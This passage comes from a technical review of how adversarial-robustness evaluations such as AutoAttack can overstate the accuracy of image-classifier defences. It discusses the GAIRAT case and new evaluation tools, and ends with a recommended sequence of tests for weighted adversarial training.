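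The last two rows are more worrying for the leaderboard. These networks use no randomness or optimisation loop and have nonzero gradients, so they seem to meet all three entry rules. AutoAttack still overestimated their accuracy by 26 and 17 points. At 60.8%, the last network would have been among the top thirty entries in the 2026 table, although the small sample makes that figure uncertain by about four points either way.

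Randomness alone does not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also built random ensembles from three adversarially trained networks with different architectures and no front end. Ordinary PGD overestimated the accuracy of these ensembles at about 65%, but AutoAttack reduced it to between 29% and 47%, slightly below the average of the individual networks under PGD. Masked gradients alone misled AutoAttack on the single networks, and choosing a network at random made the overestimate much larger. Naseer and colleagues found a related problem with random noise. FAB had reduced the accuracy of feature scattering, a defence with misleading gradients, to 40.8%, but both FAB and Square failed once the network added noise to every input. Both attacks worked again when guided by a second network without masked gradients.

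AutoAttack can also overstate the robustness of defences that act when the network classifies an image, though to a lesser degree. The defence in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) runs the network twice, first to get a provisional class and then with only the neurons that matter most for that class. Without added noise, one version raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 56.17% to 59.00%. Under an ensemble of nine attacks, including six computed on the undefended network, its accuracy was 56.12%, the same as the undefended network's.

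Adding noise to the first pass still gave a gain of 1.3 points under the nine attacks, compared with 4.1 under AutoAttack. Kulkarni and Weng explain that when an attack fails, AutoAttack returns the original image, while their transferred attacks return the version with the highest loss. That version lies close to the decision boundary, so a defence that slightly changes the network's decisions is more likely to misclassify it.

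Weighted training adds no component or extra step at test time, so these failures shouldn't affect it. Results on GAIRAT support this, since its accuracy was almost the same under an attack ensemble with margin decomposition as under AutoAttack.

Other criticisms of AutoAttack concern its realism and the computation it needs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites earlier work which found that its perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The paper mainly uses single-step attacks and PGD, because AutoAttack reduces nearly all networks without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy, which makes them hard to compare. This is sensible for ordinary classifiers, but testing a new defence this way could overstate its robustness, as happened with GAIRAT. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* saves computation by leaving out FAB and using a quarter of the test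 images, and its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than those on the leaderboard.

### New tools in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to automate more of the evaluation. In 2025, Yu, Xu and colleagues proposed scaling the logits separately for each image, which removes the need to search for one factor that suits the whole test set.

*Auto-ART* (2026) screens a network for masking before it runs the main attacks. Its trial covered ten RobustBench networks, with listed accuracies from 43.21% to 70.69%. The screening checks whether an attack has come close to a maximum of the loss. It also compares white-box with black-box results, with a threshold of 0.15 for a suspicious gap. If this means 15 percentage points of accuracy, the comparison would have missed GAIRAT, because the gap between PGD and Square was 5.1 points in the VIR paper and 12.1 in the results of Yang and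 colleagues. A lower threshold, or a comparison with an unweighted network, would be more sensitive to this weakness.

Designing adaptive attacks is the most laborious part of testing. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) measures whether language models can do it and break published defences without human help. For each defence, the model must produce 1,000 altered images within the standard perturbation limit. The benchmark reports the distribution of robust accuracy across all the defences, because an average might not distinguish weakening many defences slightly from breaking a few completely. If language models become reliable at this task, a leaderboard could run an adaptive attack on every entry, which Croce and colleagues considered too slow and too hard to standardise.

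### An order of tests for a weighted defence

GAIRAT's history suggests that tests of a new weighted method should start with the decisions that affect every later result, then move from attacks that need little compute to those that need more. Each test should also include an unweighted network trained with the same code, since GAIRAT's weakness was visible only by comparison.

1. Choose the checkpoint on held-out data. Choosing it by PGD accuracy on the test images, as in the GAIRAT paper, favours networks that resist PGD in particular. Part of the training set can serve instead, as in the experiments by Sow and colleagues. Using an attack on the logit margin for this choice would also remove the preference for PGD.

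2. Change the loss. Running PGD on the logit margin, with the same number of steps as before, takes almost no extra work. This change alone exposed most of GAIRAT's weakness, which more steps on the cross-entropy loss had not revealed.

3. Scale the logits. The attacker should try factors both above and below one, and count an image as fooled if any of them works. If accuracy drops much further for the weighted network than for the unweighted one, the weighting has probably made the cross-entropy gradient a poor guide. This helps to explain a bad result from the previous test.

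4. Run the full AutoAttack on all the test images. Its fixed settings prevent a poor choice of step size or loss from flattering the defence, and the result is comparable with the leaderboard. A gain of half a point also needs several training runs, because differences of that size can come from the random seed.

5. Run a black-box attack separately. AutoAttack passes on only the images that have survived the earlier attacks, so its combined figure does not show how strong Square is on its own. Square should therefore attack every image. If it does more damage than PGD, as it did on GAIRAT, the gradients of the loss are probably misleading.

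6. Design an adaptive attack. A weighted network has no front end to bypass, so the attack has to exploit what the weights did during training. It could concentrate on the images that received almost no weight and push each one towards every wrong class in turn. Another option is to start from adversarial images made on the unweighted network, a kind of transferred attack that the studies of GAIRAT did not try.
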